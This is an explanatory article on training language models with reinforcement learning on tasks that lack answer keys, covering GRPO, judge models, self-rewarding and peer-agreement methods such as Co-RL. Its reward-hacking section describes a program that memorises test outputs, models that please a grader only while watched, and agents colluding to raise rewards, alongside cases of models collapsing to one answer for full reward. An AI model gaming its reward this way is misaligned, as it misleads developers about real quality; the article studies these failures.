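# Training groups of language models on tasks without answer keys, and keeping them aligned

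## Tasks without an answer key and how language models are trained on them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use it after a model has learned to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. It has worked best where a program can do the scoring. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, says the method is appealing because it is often hard to demonstrate how to reach an answer but easy to check one. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result or run tests on a piece of code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists formal proofs, facts in a database and games that end in a win or a loss as things a program can check.

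Many requests to language models have no answer key. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 56.4% of language-model use is open-ended, such as creative writing, advice, brainstorming and explanations. For these tasks, researchers have proposed using several models that reward, criticise or compete with one another during training. This might teach the models nothing, or it might teach them the wrong thing, which is harder to notice.

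### Three ways to lack an answer key

A task is non-verifiable when no answer key, program or trusted checker can establish whether an output is good. The reasons can differ from task to task.

Some tasks have no right answer. A short story is the usual example, and *Tournament Style RL*, a 2026 conference paper, lists it alongside jokes, supportive advice and web-page design. Readers still prefer some stories to others, so there is something to learn from, but an absolute score for a story tends to be noisy. The paper's method therefore compares each new answer with a small, fixed set of ranked reference answers and scores it by the share of matchups it wins. Parts of such a task may still be checkable. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) prints a rubric (a checklist for the grader) for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition.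 A grader can count the artefacts, but whether the answer conveys a sense of intrigue is a matter of taste.

A long mathematical proof is either valid or not, but someone has to check it line by line to find out, and reinforcement learning needs an enormous number of such checks. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps with 512 outputs each, or about 5.3 million outputs to score. Mathematicians could not feasibly check that many proofs by hand. Slow evaluation also limits training on more ordinary tasks. The paper reports little use of large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took so long. Translating a proof into a formal language such as Lean, in which a program checks every step, makes the task verifiable, so more proof tasks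 become verifiable as translation gets easier.

Some tasks produce outputs that no available model can check, however long it works on them. An example would be an explanation for an odd experimental result, proposed by a model that knows the field better than any available judge. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of reward design, points out that without a ground truth, an invented but plausible reasoning step is indistinguishable from a valid one. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) expect correct labels to become scarcer as models approach or exceed the level that people can reliably evaluate.

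A developer with doubts about a judge of stories can ask more readers, and one with doubts about proofs can pay an expert to check a sample. Neither remedy works when an output is beyond every available judge, since even ten judges who agree may share a mistake. A method that improves short fiction may therefore do nothing for open research, even though researchers call both "non-verifiable".

### One step of training

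The model being trained is called the *policy*. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, and training changes those probabilities. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy during training, and the *reward* is the number the scorer gives that output.

A widely used algorithm for turning rewards into changes is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares rollouts with one another. For each prompt the policy produces a group of them (64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in DeepSeek-R1), each rollout gets a reward, and the algorithm converts the rewards into *advantages*:

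$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group, and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread around their mean.

Suppose the prompt asks for an essay, the policy writes four, and a model acting as judge scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5. The mean is 6, and the differences from it are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The standard deviation is the square root of 1.5, about 1.22. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of roughly 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update then makes the words of the first essay more likely in answer to that prompt and the words of the last two less likely, while the second essay contributes nothing. Clipping limits how much the update can gain by changing any one probability, so that a single lucky batch does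 not move the policy too far.

Only differences within the group count, so a judge that scores every essay two points too high does no harm, and the model learns nothing from a group with four identical scores. Dividing by the standard deviation can, however, magnify small differences. If the essays had scored 5.1, 5, 5 and 5, the first would have received an advantage of 1.73, the same as one correct answer among three wrong ones. An answer key separates right from wrong, but a difference of a tenth of a point from a judge may be noise. Some variants, including the one that Motwani and colleagues use, subtract the mean and skip the division.

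GRPO usually also penalises the policy for drifting from a *reference model*, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The penalty grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and a coefficient, β, sets its weight. According to *DeepSeekMath*, the standard reason for the penalty is to stop the policy from over-optimising against an imperfect reward model. The penalty can be weak. DeepSeek's researchers set β to 0.04 for DeepSeekMath but to 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1, where they also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point over a long run. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) left the penalty out by default because they saw no better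 performance with it.

### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an answer key or an automatic check. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained this way, with rules that checked the final answer and the format but did not grade the reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), attributes the difficulty of RLVR to exploration, because the reward is fairly clean but successes can be rare. The survey also warns that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, though neither fault made an answer wrong.

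When answers can't be checked, a judge can evaluate them instead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a judge model's verdicts instead. Lambert traces the term to Anthropic's work on "Constitutional AI", in which a model chose between two answers based on written principles. His rule of thumb is that AI preference data is less noisy than human preference data but more biased. Bias is the more serious problem in reinforcement learning, because noise tends to average out over thousands of rollouts, while bias pushes the policy in the same direction at every step.

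Developers combine the two sources. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a released model of that name, describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a judge for non-verifiable prompts that compares each response with a fixed reference answer. A model also acted as verifier for science and engineering questions, which were classed as verifiable, so RLVR and RLAIF are less distinct in practice than their definitions suggest.

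The case for judge models rests largely on the idea that judging an output is easier than producing it. Motwani and colleagues tested this on fiction. A small open model, Qwen3-4B, wrote several stories for a prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the best. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, rated the chosen stories above single attempts more than half the time, even with only two stories to choose from. The margin grew with the number of stories, and an 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 4-billion one. This is decent evidence for stories, though another model judged which ones were better. It does not carry over to outputs that no judge can check.

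Self-rewarding training derives the reward from the policy's own judgments or outputs. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a version of Llama 2 70B write four answers to each prompt and score them out of five. The model then trained to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the updated model repeated the process. In ordinary RLAIF the judge is usually *frozen*, meaning its weights stay fixed while the policy trains, but here the judge changed along with the policy. Between the first and third versions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve.

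Later self-rewarding methods often don't use written verdicts. One of them treats the most common answer among the policy's own rollouts as correct (a *pseudo-label*) and rewards the rollouts that match it. Yang and colleagues warn that such feedback can reinforce a model's existing errors, in the worst case until training collapses.

### Reward hacking and alignment

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts lists and tests it on three lists. A program that stores the three expected outputs and returns them passes every test without sorting anything. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats such exploits as the only failure mode of RLVR, because RLVR computes the reward without a learned reward model. A judge model adds further weaknesses. Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards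 only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one stage of training because longer use risked reward hacking.

People sometimes call a model *aligned* when users like its answers. The stricter sense, which matters more for safety, is that the trained model pursues what its developers and users intend, also where the reward cannot see. There is nearly always such a place. In DeepSeek-R1, the reward model for helpfulness read only the final summary of a response, so as to interfere less with the reasoning before it. A response could therefore earn full marks for helpfulness on top of reasoning that its developers would not endorse. (A separate safety model did read the whole response.)

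Reward hacking produces a gap between reward and real quality on the training task itself, which is detectable if someone can measure the quality. Misalignment may produce no such gap, because a model that has learned to help the user and a model that has learned to produce whatever its grader scores highly can behave identically as long as the grader is present and correct. On a non-verifiable task, developers have fewer ways to find out when the grader is wrong.

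### Why train several agents

A model that grades itself tends to miss the errors it is prone to make. Adding other agents (an agent is a model in a particular role) might help. One agent's reward can then be a *peer reward*, computed from the outputs or verdicts of the others. Yang and colleagues argue that separately trained models make partly different errors, so one can correct a mistake that the other would keep confirming.

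Criticism could make answers easier to check. The *generator* is the agent that produces the answer, and a *critic* comments on it or argues against it. A judge who cannot work through a whole proof may still be able to examine the one line that a critic objects to. Competition keeps a task hard as long as the opponent keeps improving, whereas a policy can learn to satisfy everything on a fixed checklist.

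These benefits are not guaranteed. Yang and colleagues found that errors overlap more between models from the same family than between models from different families. Agents that reward one another may also fall into *collusion*, where they all behave in a way that raises their rewards but defeats the purpose of the training.

Much multi-agent training still relies on answer keys. In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a generator, a verifier that criticises its draft and a refiner that writes the final version, all from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They scored each critique, without hand labelling, by the share of the refiner's subsequent answers that were correct, and each draft by the average score of its critiques. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the three models together improved on the single model by 15.66% in relative terms. The method passes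 credit back from the final answer to the earlier steps, but that credit comes from a program that compares the final answer with the known one, so without an answer key there is no training signal.

*MARTI* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) is an open-source framework for training groups of agents that accepts rewards from judge models as well as from rules. Its experiments, however, are on mathematics, with rule-based rewards or majority votes. They also compare a group with a single model. Before any multi-agent training, debating agents built on Llama-3.2-3B averaged 19.5% across three mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the 20.4% that the single model reached by majority vote over four attempts. After both were trained with reinforcement learning, the debaters were slightly ahead, at 32.1% against 30.0%.

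## A proposal to train a group of weak models without a verifier

The models in MALT could learn from one another because a program compared their final answers with known ones. In *Multi-Agent Training for Open Domains without Verifiers*, a short research proposal for a PhD fellowship from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Taeyoun Kim asks how to train a group of models when there is no such program and no stronger model to check the answers instead. Kim gives proving the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a task that no verifier can check, but the same question arises for any task on which all available models fail.

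### Negative training and peer training

Kim assumes a group of models that can neither solve the task nor tell a good solution from a bad one. Reinforcement learning needs some of both abilities, because there is no reward without a verifier, and the reward stays near zero if the models almost never produce a good solution. Kim would reproduce this situation in experiments by selecting prompts on which every model fails over many attempts. Researchers could test the plan by choosing problems with known answers and hiding the answers during training.

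In the first stage, *negative training*, each model trains alone, and every rollout it produces gets a reward of −1. The reasoning is that the model's answers are bad, so moving away from them ought to help. Kim expects this only to lift the outputs above trivial ones so that a verifier can work with them, and does not expect it to converge or to point towards correct answers.

The second stage is *peer training*. At each step, one model produces rollouts and the others judge them. Their pooled verdict, such as a majority vote, becomes the reward. The improved model then acts as a judge when another model is trained.

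Kim gives three reasons why pooling the verdicts of poor judges might produce a useful verdict. Models from different families have different reasoning habits, and negative training should improve each model's judgment as well as its answers. Voting and ensembling often give better results than the individual models do. And if checking an answer is easier than generating one, models of equal strength may be able to check one another.

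Majority voting helps only if the judges are right more than half the time. If five judges are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 68% of the time. If each is right half the time, so is the majority, and if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Kim's diagram puts the models' initial ability to verify at about zero, so the proposal relies largely on negative training to raise the judges above chance before voting can help.

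The proposal reports no experiments testing its plan. Kim's publication list, whose latest papers date from 2025, contains no paper that tests the framework. The closest later work, by other researchers, is *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), in which several models learn from their pooled answer.

### Why a constant penalty has no direction

Kim proposes an objective in the style of REINFORCE, a simple algorithm from 1992 that underlies most later ones. It changes the model's weights in the direction

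$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) \,\right]$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy gives to output $y$, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The average runs over outputs freshly sampled from the current policy. If every output gets −1, the average becomes

$$-\sum_y \pi(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y) = -\sum_y \nabla \pi(y) = -\nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = -\nabla 1 = 0$$

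The probabilities of all possible outputs sum to one whatever the model's weights are, so a model can't make every output less likely. Lowering the probability of one output raises the probability of others, and on average the changes cancel.

A small example shows the cancellation. Suppose a model chooses answer A with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.1, and C is correct. The model has a score (a *logit*) for each answer and converts the scores into probabilities. After a reward of −1, the sampled answer's score falls by the learning rate times one minus that answer's probability, and each other answer's score rises by the learning rate times its own probability.

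| Sampled answer | How often | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | 20% | +0.7 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| C | 10% | +0.7 | +0.2 | −0.9 |
| Average | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct answer gains a little nine times out of ten and loses a lot the tenth time. The calculation doesn't use the fact that C is correct, so every number in the table would be the same if A were the correct answer.

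Any single batch will still move the model, because a finite sample never matches the probabilities exactly, but this movement is sampling noise and shrinks with larger batches. GRPO would remove the noise too, since a group of identical rewards gives it no learning signal. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had to switch off their software's normalisation step in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* because it would have erased a constant reward.

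A developer could instead sample once from the base model and keep training against that fixed set. (Reusing a batch for several updates, a common economy, goes some way in this direction.) The averages no longer cancel once the model has moved. Writing $\pi_0$ for the base model, the quantity that training now increases is

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\log \pi(y)\right] = H(\pi_0) + \text{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

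The entropy $H(\pi_0)$ is constant, so the only effect of training is to raise the KL divergence from the base model. At the start, $\pi$ equals $\pi_0$, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient vanishes. The gradient therefore favors no direction at first, but once the model moves away from $\pi_0$, training keeps pushing it the same way.

The direction it leans depends on which samples are drawn. With ten fixed samples from the three-answer model, the most likely outcome is seven As, two Bs and one C, but other outcomes are also common.

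| Ten samples (A, B, C) | First change in scores | Answer that takes over if training continues |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | none | none |
| 8, 1, 1 | A down, B up | B |
| 6, 2, 2 | A up, C down | A |
| 7, 3, 0 | B down, C up | C |

Each of these draws has a probability between 6% and 12%. The same model with the same penalty can end up putting all its probability on any one of the three answers, depending on which answers were overrepresented in the sample by chance.

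A language model writing a proof has far more than three options, and almost all of them are wrong. The divergence also has no upper limit, so the objective gives no stopping point, and the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model would work directly against that objective. Kim acknowledges part of this, warning that negative training can push updates in any direction and leave a model misaligned or degenerate. The stage might supply variety, since several models would drift in different directions. Variety is useful when something can pick out the good variants, but the group can't do that.

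### Learning from wrong answers when a checker finds them

Several published results appear to support negative training. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, on 7,500 competition problems and updated it only on its wrong answers. Its accuracy on the MATH test set rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, close to the 76.3% achieved with ordinary GRPO. Training only on correct answers gave 74.1%.

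They also measured *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 96.9% of the MATH problems. Training on wrong answers left that figure unchanged, while training on correct answers cut it to 91.2%. The difference may come from the gradients. Rewarding a correct answer lowers the probability of everything else, including other correct solutions, whereas penalising a wrong answer spreads its probability among the alternatives in proportion to their existing probabilities.

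In these experiments, however, an answer key decided which answers were wrong, and only those were penalised. The reward was effectively −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, which is the ordinary reward of 0 for wrong and 1 for right with 1 subtracted. With fresh samples, subtracting a constant does not change the expected gradient, so "negative-only" training with a checker pushes towards correct answers on average, just as ordinary training does. The differences that Zhu and colleagues found come from finite batches and reused samples, and are not evidence for penalising every answer.

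When a model never succeeds, the checker stops helping. *NFT* (2025), which develops another way to train on wrong answers, states the relation

$$r_q\, \pi^+ + (1 - r_q)\, \pi^- = \pi_{\text{old}}$$

Here $r_q$ is the share of correct answers to question $q$, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the distributions of correct and wrong answers, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that produced them. If the model gets 30% right, we can work out $\pi^+$ from $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi^-$. If $r_q$ is zero, as in Kim's starting point, the equation reduces to $\pi^- = \pi_{\text{old}}$. All of the model's answers are then wrong, and we can't use them to work out what a correct one would look like.

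*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much starting ability matters. On SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B began with a score of 1.5. Full training with correct rewards raised it to 42.6, and training on correct answers alone raised it to 24.8. Training on wrong answers alone left it at 1.5 and took a Llama model from 0.8 to 0.0. On the MATH500 benchmark, where the Qwen model was already strong, wrong answers alone recovered nearly all of the gain from full training. The Llama model was an exception to this pattern, because it was weak at mathematics but still gained 4.4 points from wrong answers alone, compared with 6.1 from full training.

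The same experiments may offer the best hope that a reward with no information can help. Random rewards raised Qwen's MATH500 score from 40.8 to 57.5, presumably by bringing out skills it already had, and lifted its SynLogic score to 10.2. But its score on BBH, another reasoning benchmark, fell from 45.2 to 32.7, and Llama got worse on MATH500. Random rewards also vary from one rollout to the next, unlike a constant penalty.

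Zhu and colleagues found that, even with a checker, training on penalties alone led performance to decline after hundreds of steps, and that giving correct answers a tenth of the usual weight prevented this. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces the use of negative examples back to Patrick Winston's work on "near misses" in 1970. A near miss is instructive because a teacher knows what it narrowly missed. In Kim's first stage, nobody knows whether a rollout is a near miss or nonsense, and both get −1.

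### When checking is easier than generating

If negative training adds nothing but noise, peer training has to start from whatever ability to judge the models already have. How much that is worth can be measured. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

$J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers from generator $f$. The first term is the average quality after verifier $g$ has scored those answers and a rule $w$ has reweighted them, for instance by dropping everything below eight out of ten. If 40% of a model's answers are correct overall and 55% of those that pass the filter are correct, the gap is 15 points. Training the model on the filtered answers can then raise its accuracy to about 55%. The gap is positive whenever the weights correlate positively with real quality, so the verifier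 can be quite poor as long as it is better than chance on the generator's own answers.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, had models score them, and used answer keys only to measure the result. The smallest models, such as Qwen-2 0.5B, had a gap of zero or less with nearly every scoring method, though they got a fair number of questions right. When one model judged another, the gap grew as the judge got larger, and shrank as the generator got larger and its mistakes became harder to spot. A small model judging a larger one did not always produce a gain.

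The gap also depended on the kind of task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point, even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to check an answer against. Sudoku should be easier to check, since a filled grid only has to satisfy a few simple rules. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% of four-by-four puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 percentage points. The versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained nothing, which suggests that a task can be easy to check in principle but still too hard for a particular model to check.

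Kim cites this work to support letting equals judge one another. It supports that for models with some skill at the task, but it is more a reason for caution with models chosen because they all fail. In these experiments, the ability to verify tended to appear along with general capability and did not substitute for it.

Some evidence supports pooling. A single Qwen-2 model with 72 billion parameters judged answers by three methods. Keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. The methods made partly different mistakes, as Kim hopes different models will. But the gap fell close to zero within two or three rounds of generating, filtering and training, in models from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

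### What a closed group can learn

The underlying difficulty is that a group of models that trains on its own outputs has no obvious source of new information. Kim calls this the *no free lunch* problem. One answer is that the group needs no new information, because training can make a model reliably produce what it used to produce only occasionally, an effect called *sharpening*. A model that solves a problem once in 50 attempts can come to solve it every time. This is a large practical gain, but the model could already find the solution.

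Pass@k helps distinguish sharpening from new ability. In the repeated cycles that Song and colleagues ran, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The models became more reliable but could solve a narrower range of problems, perhaps because they rejected rare correct answers. This can happen even with a real checker. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that RLVR tends to raise average accuracy while lowering pass@256. However, in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO lowered pass@256 on MATH but raised it from 46.7% to 50.0% on the 2025 AIME.

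Sharpening can also make a model more accurate than its initial majority vote. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, using its own majority answers as pseudo-labels. Before training, the majority of 16 attempts was right on 54.2% of problems. After training, the model reached 62.1%, presumably because practice on some problems helped with others. On SynLogic, where the model could initially do almost nothing, the same method raised its score only from 1.5 to 1.8.

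The *data-processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory, sets a formal limit. If a quantity depends on the world only through some data, then no processing of those data can increase what it reveals about the world. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) applies this to self-training. Let $X$ be the facts in question and $Z_t$ the state of the model after round $t$. If the model generates all its own training data and nothing else comes in, then

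$$I(X; Z_{t+1}) \le I(X; Z_t)$$

where $I$ is *mutual information*, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Finite samples and imperfect training usually make the inequality strict, so the loop loses information.

For a group, $Z_t$ must represent all the models together. An individual model can still learn a great deal from the others. For example, if its training data didn't cover organic chemistry, it can learn the subject from a model whose data did. But the group's total knowledge cannot grow without an *outside signal*, such as a human label, an experiment or a trusted checker. Different models can therefore teach each other things that copies of one model cannot, but only until they have shared what they know.

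*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inequality assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, so it rules out less than it seems to. Such an observer would learn nothing from a proof, because the theorem already follows from the axioms, but mathematicians, who have to find the proof, learn a lot. The paper's main example is AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. Computation can increase the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, which the paper proposes to measure with a quantity called *epiplexity*.

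*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) distinguishes computation, which can make implicit information accessible, from observation, which adds new information. A closed group could in principle work out a new proof, since the axioms imply it, but not the result of an experiment that its existing knowledge leaves open. Open research usually involves both computation and observation.

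AlphaZero offers only limited support for Kim's framework, however, because the rules of chess settle who has won and stay fixed while the program trains. A group of weak models arguing over a proof has no fixed rule that settles who is right. It may derive a new but false result, reward it, and build on it. The main limit on training with proofs is therefore whether the group's verdicts track validity at all, and no theorem about information guarantees that they will.

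*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed six closed-loop self-training methods for 15 rounds each on Qwen3-4B-Base. With all six, performance rose, levelled off and then declined. In one of them, R-Zero, a questioner writes problems, a solver answers them, and the solver's most common answer serves as the pseudo-label. The questioner's reward is highest when about half of the solver's attempts agree with that answer. The solver's accuracy on held-out MATH problems peaked at 43.0% in round 4 and fell to 28.9% by round 15. Pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6% over the same rounds, and the average number of distinct correct solutions per problem nearly halved.

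Wang and colleagues also looked for an early warning by fitting a small language model to each round's questions and answers, then measuring how much worse it predicted the next round's text. When the difference approached zero, the loop had stopped producing anything new. This happened one to four rounds before accuracy peaked, and using this signal to decide when to stop training raised average accuracy from 39.0% to 46.3%. The signal measures novelty, not truth, so a model that drifted into nonsense would also appear to have plenty left to learn. It is therefore a poor safeguard for negative training, which will most likely produce unfamiliar text.

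Adding selected external problems after the closed loop had stopped producing gains raised the average across seven mathematics benchmarks by a further 2.1 points. Kim proposes a broadly similar remedy, mixing tasks with checkable answers into the training.

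## Rewarding agreement between separately trained models

Kim's plan relies on weak models to judge one another's answers. In Co-RL, which Yang and colleagues published in August 2026, each model only has to answer the question. It earns a reward when its answer matches the one that another model gives most often, so the method needs no judge model or answer key.

### How one model labels questions for another

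For each question, two models each write K solutions (12 in the text experiments), and a program extracts the final answer from each solution. Each model's most common answer becomes the other model's pseudo-label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise, and GRPO then updates each model on its own solutions. The models share no weights and exchange only these pseudo-labels. With three models, the setup is a ring in which each model takes its pseudo-labels from one other.

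The main alternative is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied to a single model, using the model's own majority answer as the pseudo-label.

Suppose A answers 12, 12 and 15, while B answers 15, 15 and 12. Under TTRL, A's label is 12, its rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and its advantages are about 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41. Under Co-RL, A's label is B's majority answer, 15, so A's advantages change sign and training pushes A toward 15 instead of 12. If B's majority answer had been 20, which A never gave, all of A's rewards would have been 0 and A would have learned nothing from the question.

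The earlier *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) pools all the models' votes into one label, giving more weight to models whose own attempts agree with one another. Each model therefore helps set its own label, which Co-RL rules out.

### What happens when a model follows its own majority

TTRL trains a model on the test questions without their answers. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

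The AIME gain is surprising, because at the start the majority answer was right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute it to "lucky hits", in which a wrong label still gives 0 to every other wrong answer, as an answer key would. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total, and 92% of the individual rewards were correct.

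That figure slightly overstates how well the method works. When the label is wrong, every solution that gets a reward of 1 is wrong too, and GRPO gives rare successes large advantages. If a sixth of the solutions match the label, each of them gets an advantage of about 2.2, while each of the others, including any correct ones, gets about −0.4. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer tends towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

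Taking more samples reduces only part of the error in majority-vote labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits this error in two. One part comes from sampling too few answers. The other arises when a wrong answer really is the model's most common one, and in general nobody can detect that without outside supervision.

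Longer training can end in collapse. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own majority answers to DAPO, a set of 17,398 competition problems. At first, accuracy on other tests rose about as fast as it did when the model was trained on true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward the model gave itself jumped. By then the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

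A model that always gives the same answer gets the maximum reward, because it always agrees with itself. Once all its rollouts earn the same reward, no learning signal remains to correct it. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the top speed of a wheel, and both answers earned full reward.

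Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which a labelled sample of 1% of the problems was enough to locate.
- They computed the labels once, with the original model, and never updated them. Training became much more stable and performed about as well.
- They kept only the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse considerably. The size of the majority can serve as the measure of ease, so this needs no answer key.

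*CoVerRL* (2026) instead has the model check the solutions behind its majority answer and drops the question if most of the checks fail, but the model is still grading itself.

### When a peer corrects and when it misleads

Yang and colleagues analyse a single question and lump all wrong answers together. Let $p$ be the probability that a model answers correctly, $C$ the number of correct answers among its $K$ rollouts, and $\eta$ the learning rate. For a model that follows its own majority, $p$ changes on average at the rate

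$$\dot p = \eta\, p(1-p)\; \mathbb{E}\left[\text{sign}\left(C - \tfrac{K}{2}\right) \frac{\sqrt{C(K-C)}}{K}\right]$$

The sign is positive when the majority is right and negative when it is wrong. The square-root term is the spread of the rewards, which is zero when all the rollouts agree.

With $K = 3$, only split votes matter. Two of three answers are right with probability $3p^2(1-p)$, which pushes $p$ up, and one of three is right with probability $3p(1-p)^2$, which pushes it down by the same amount. The rate simplifies to

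$$\dot p = \sqrt{2}\,\eta\, p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half and negative when it is below, so a model that starts at $p = 0.6$ drifts towards 1 and one that starts at $p = 0.4$ drifts towards 0. The paper's second proposition states this result for every odd $K$ of at least 3.

Under Co-RL, the direction depends on the peer. The majority of B's three answers is right with probability $V(p_B) = 3p_B^2 - 2p_B^3$, and A changes at the rate

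$$\dot p_A = \sqrt{2}\,\eta\, p_A^2(1-p_A)^2\,[2V(p_B) - 1]$$

A's own accuracy affects only how fast it moves. If A starts at 0.4 and B at 0.6, B's majority is right 64.8% of the time, so the bracket is +0.296 for A. A's majority is right 35.2% of the time, so the bracket is −0.296 for B. The factor $p^2(1-p)^2$ is 0.0576 for both. A therefore rises at 0.024η and B falls at the same rate. Their sum stays at 1, and both approach 0.5, where each vote is equally likely to be right or wrong.

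The result agrees with the paper's theorem. If $p_A + p_B$ starts above 1, both models end up always right. If it starts below 1, both end up always wrong, and if it is exactly 1, $p_A$ and $p_B$ both approach 0.5. This last case is unstable, so in practice the noise of training would push both models toward being always right or always wrong.

| Start (A, B) | Each following its own majority | Each following the other |
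|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 (unstable) |
| 0.4, 0.7 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.3, 0.6 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

The paper emphasises that Co-RL enlarges the set of starting points from which both models become right, but it equally enlarges the set from which both become wrong. Yang and colleagues give the example of two models that are right 90% and 20% of the time on half of the questions, with the roles reversed on the other half. Trained alone, each model would end at 50% accuracy, and trained together they reach 100%. If the numbers were 80% and 10% instead, each would still end at 50% alone, but together they would fall to 0%. The method helps if the two models' chances of being right add up to more than 100% on most questions, and a developer cannot learn from the theory whether they do.

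Voting usually works better on real questions than in this model. A mathematics problem has many possible wrong answers, so the correct answer can still win the vote when a language model is right only 30% of the time, provided its errors are scattered. Training can still collapse, because two models that both answer 0 to everything earn full reward from each other, just as one model does from itself. Two models are less likely to settle on the same answer, and they did not do so in the experiments. Those runs covered only two passes over the text problems, so longer training might still lead to collapse.

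### Results with mixed pairs of models

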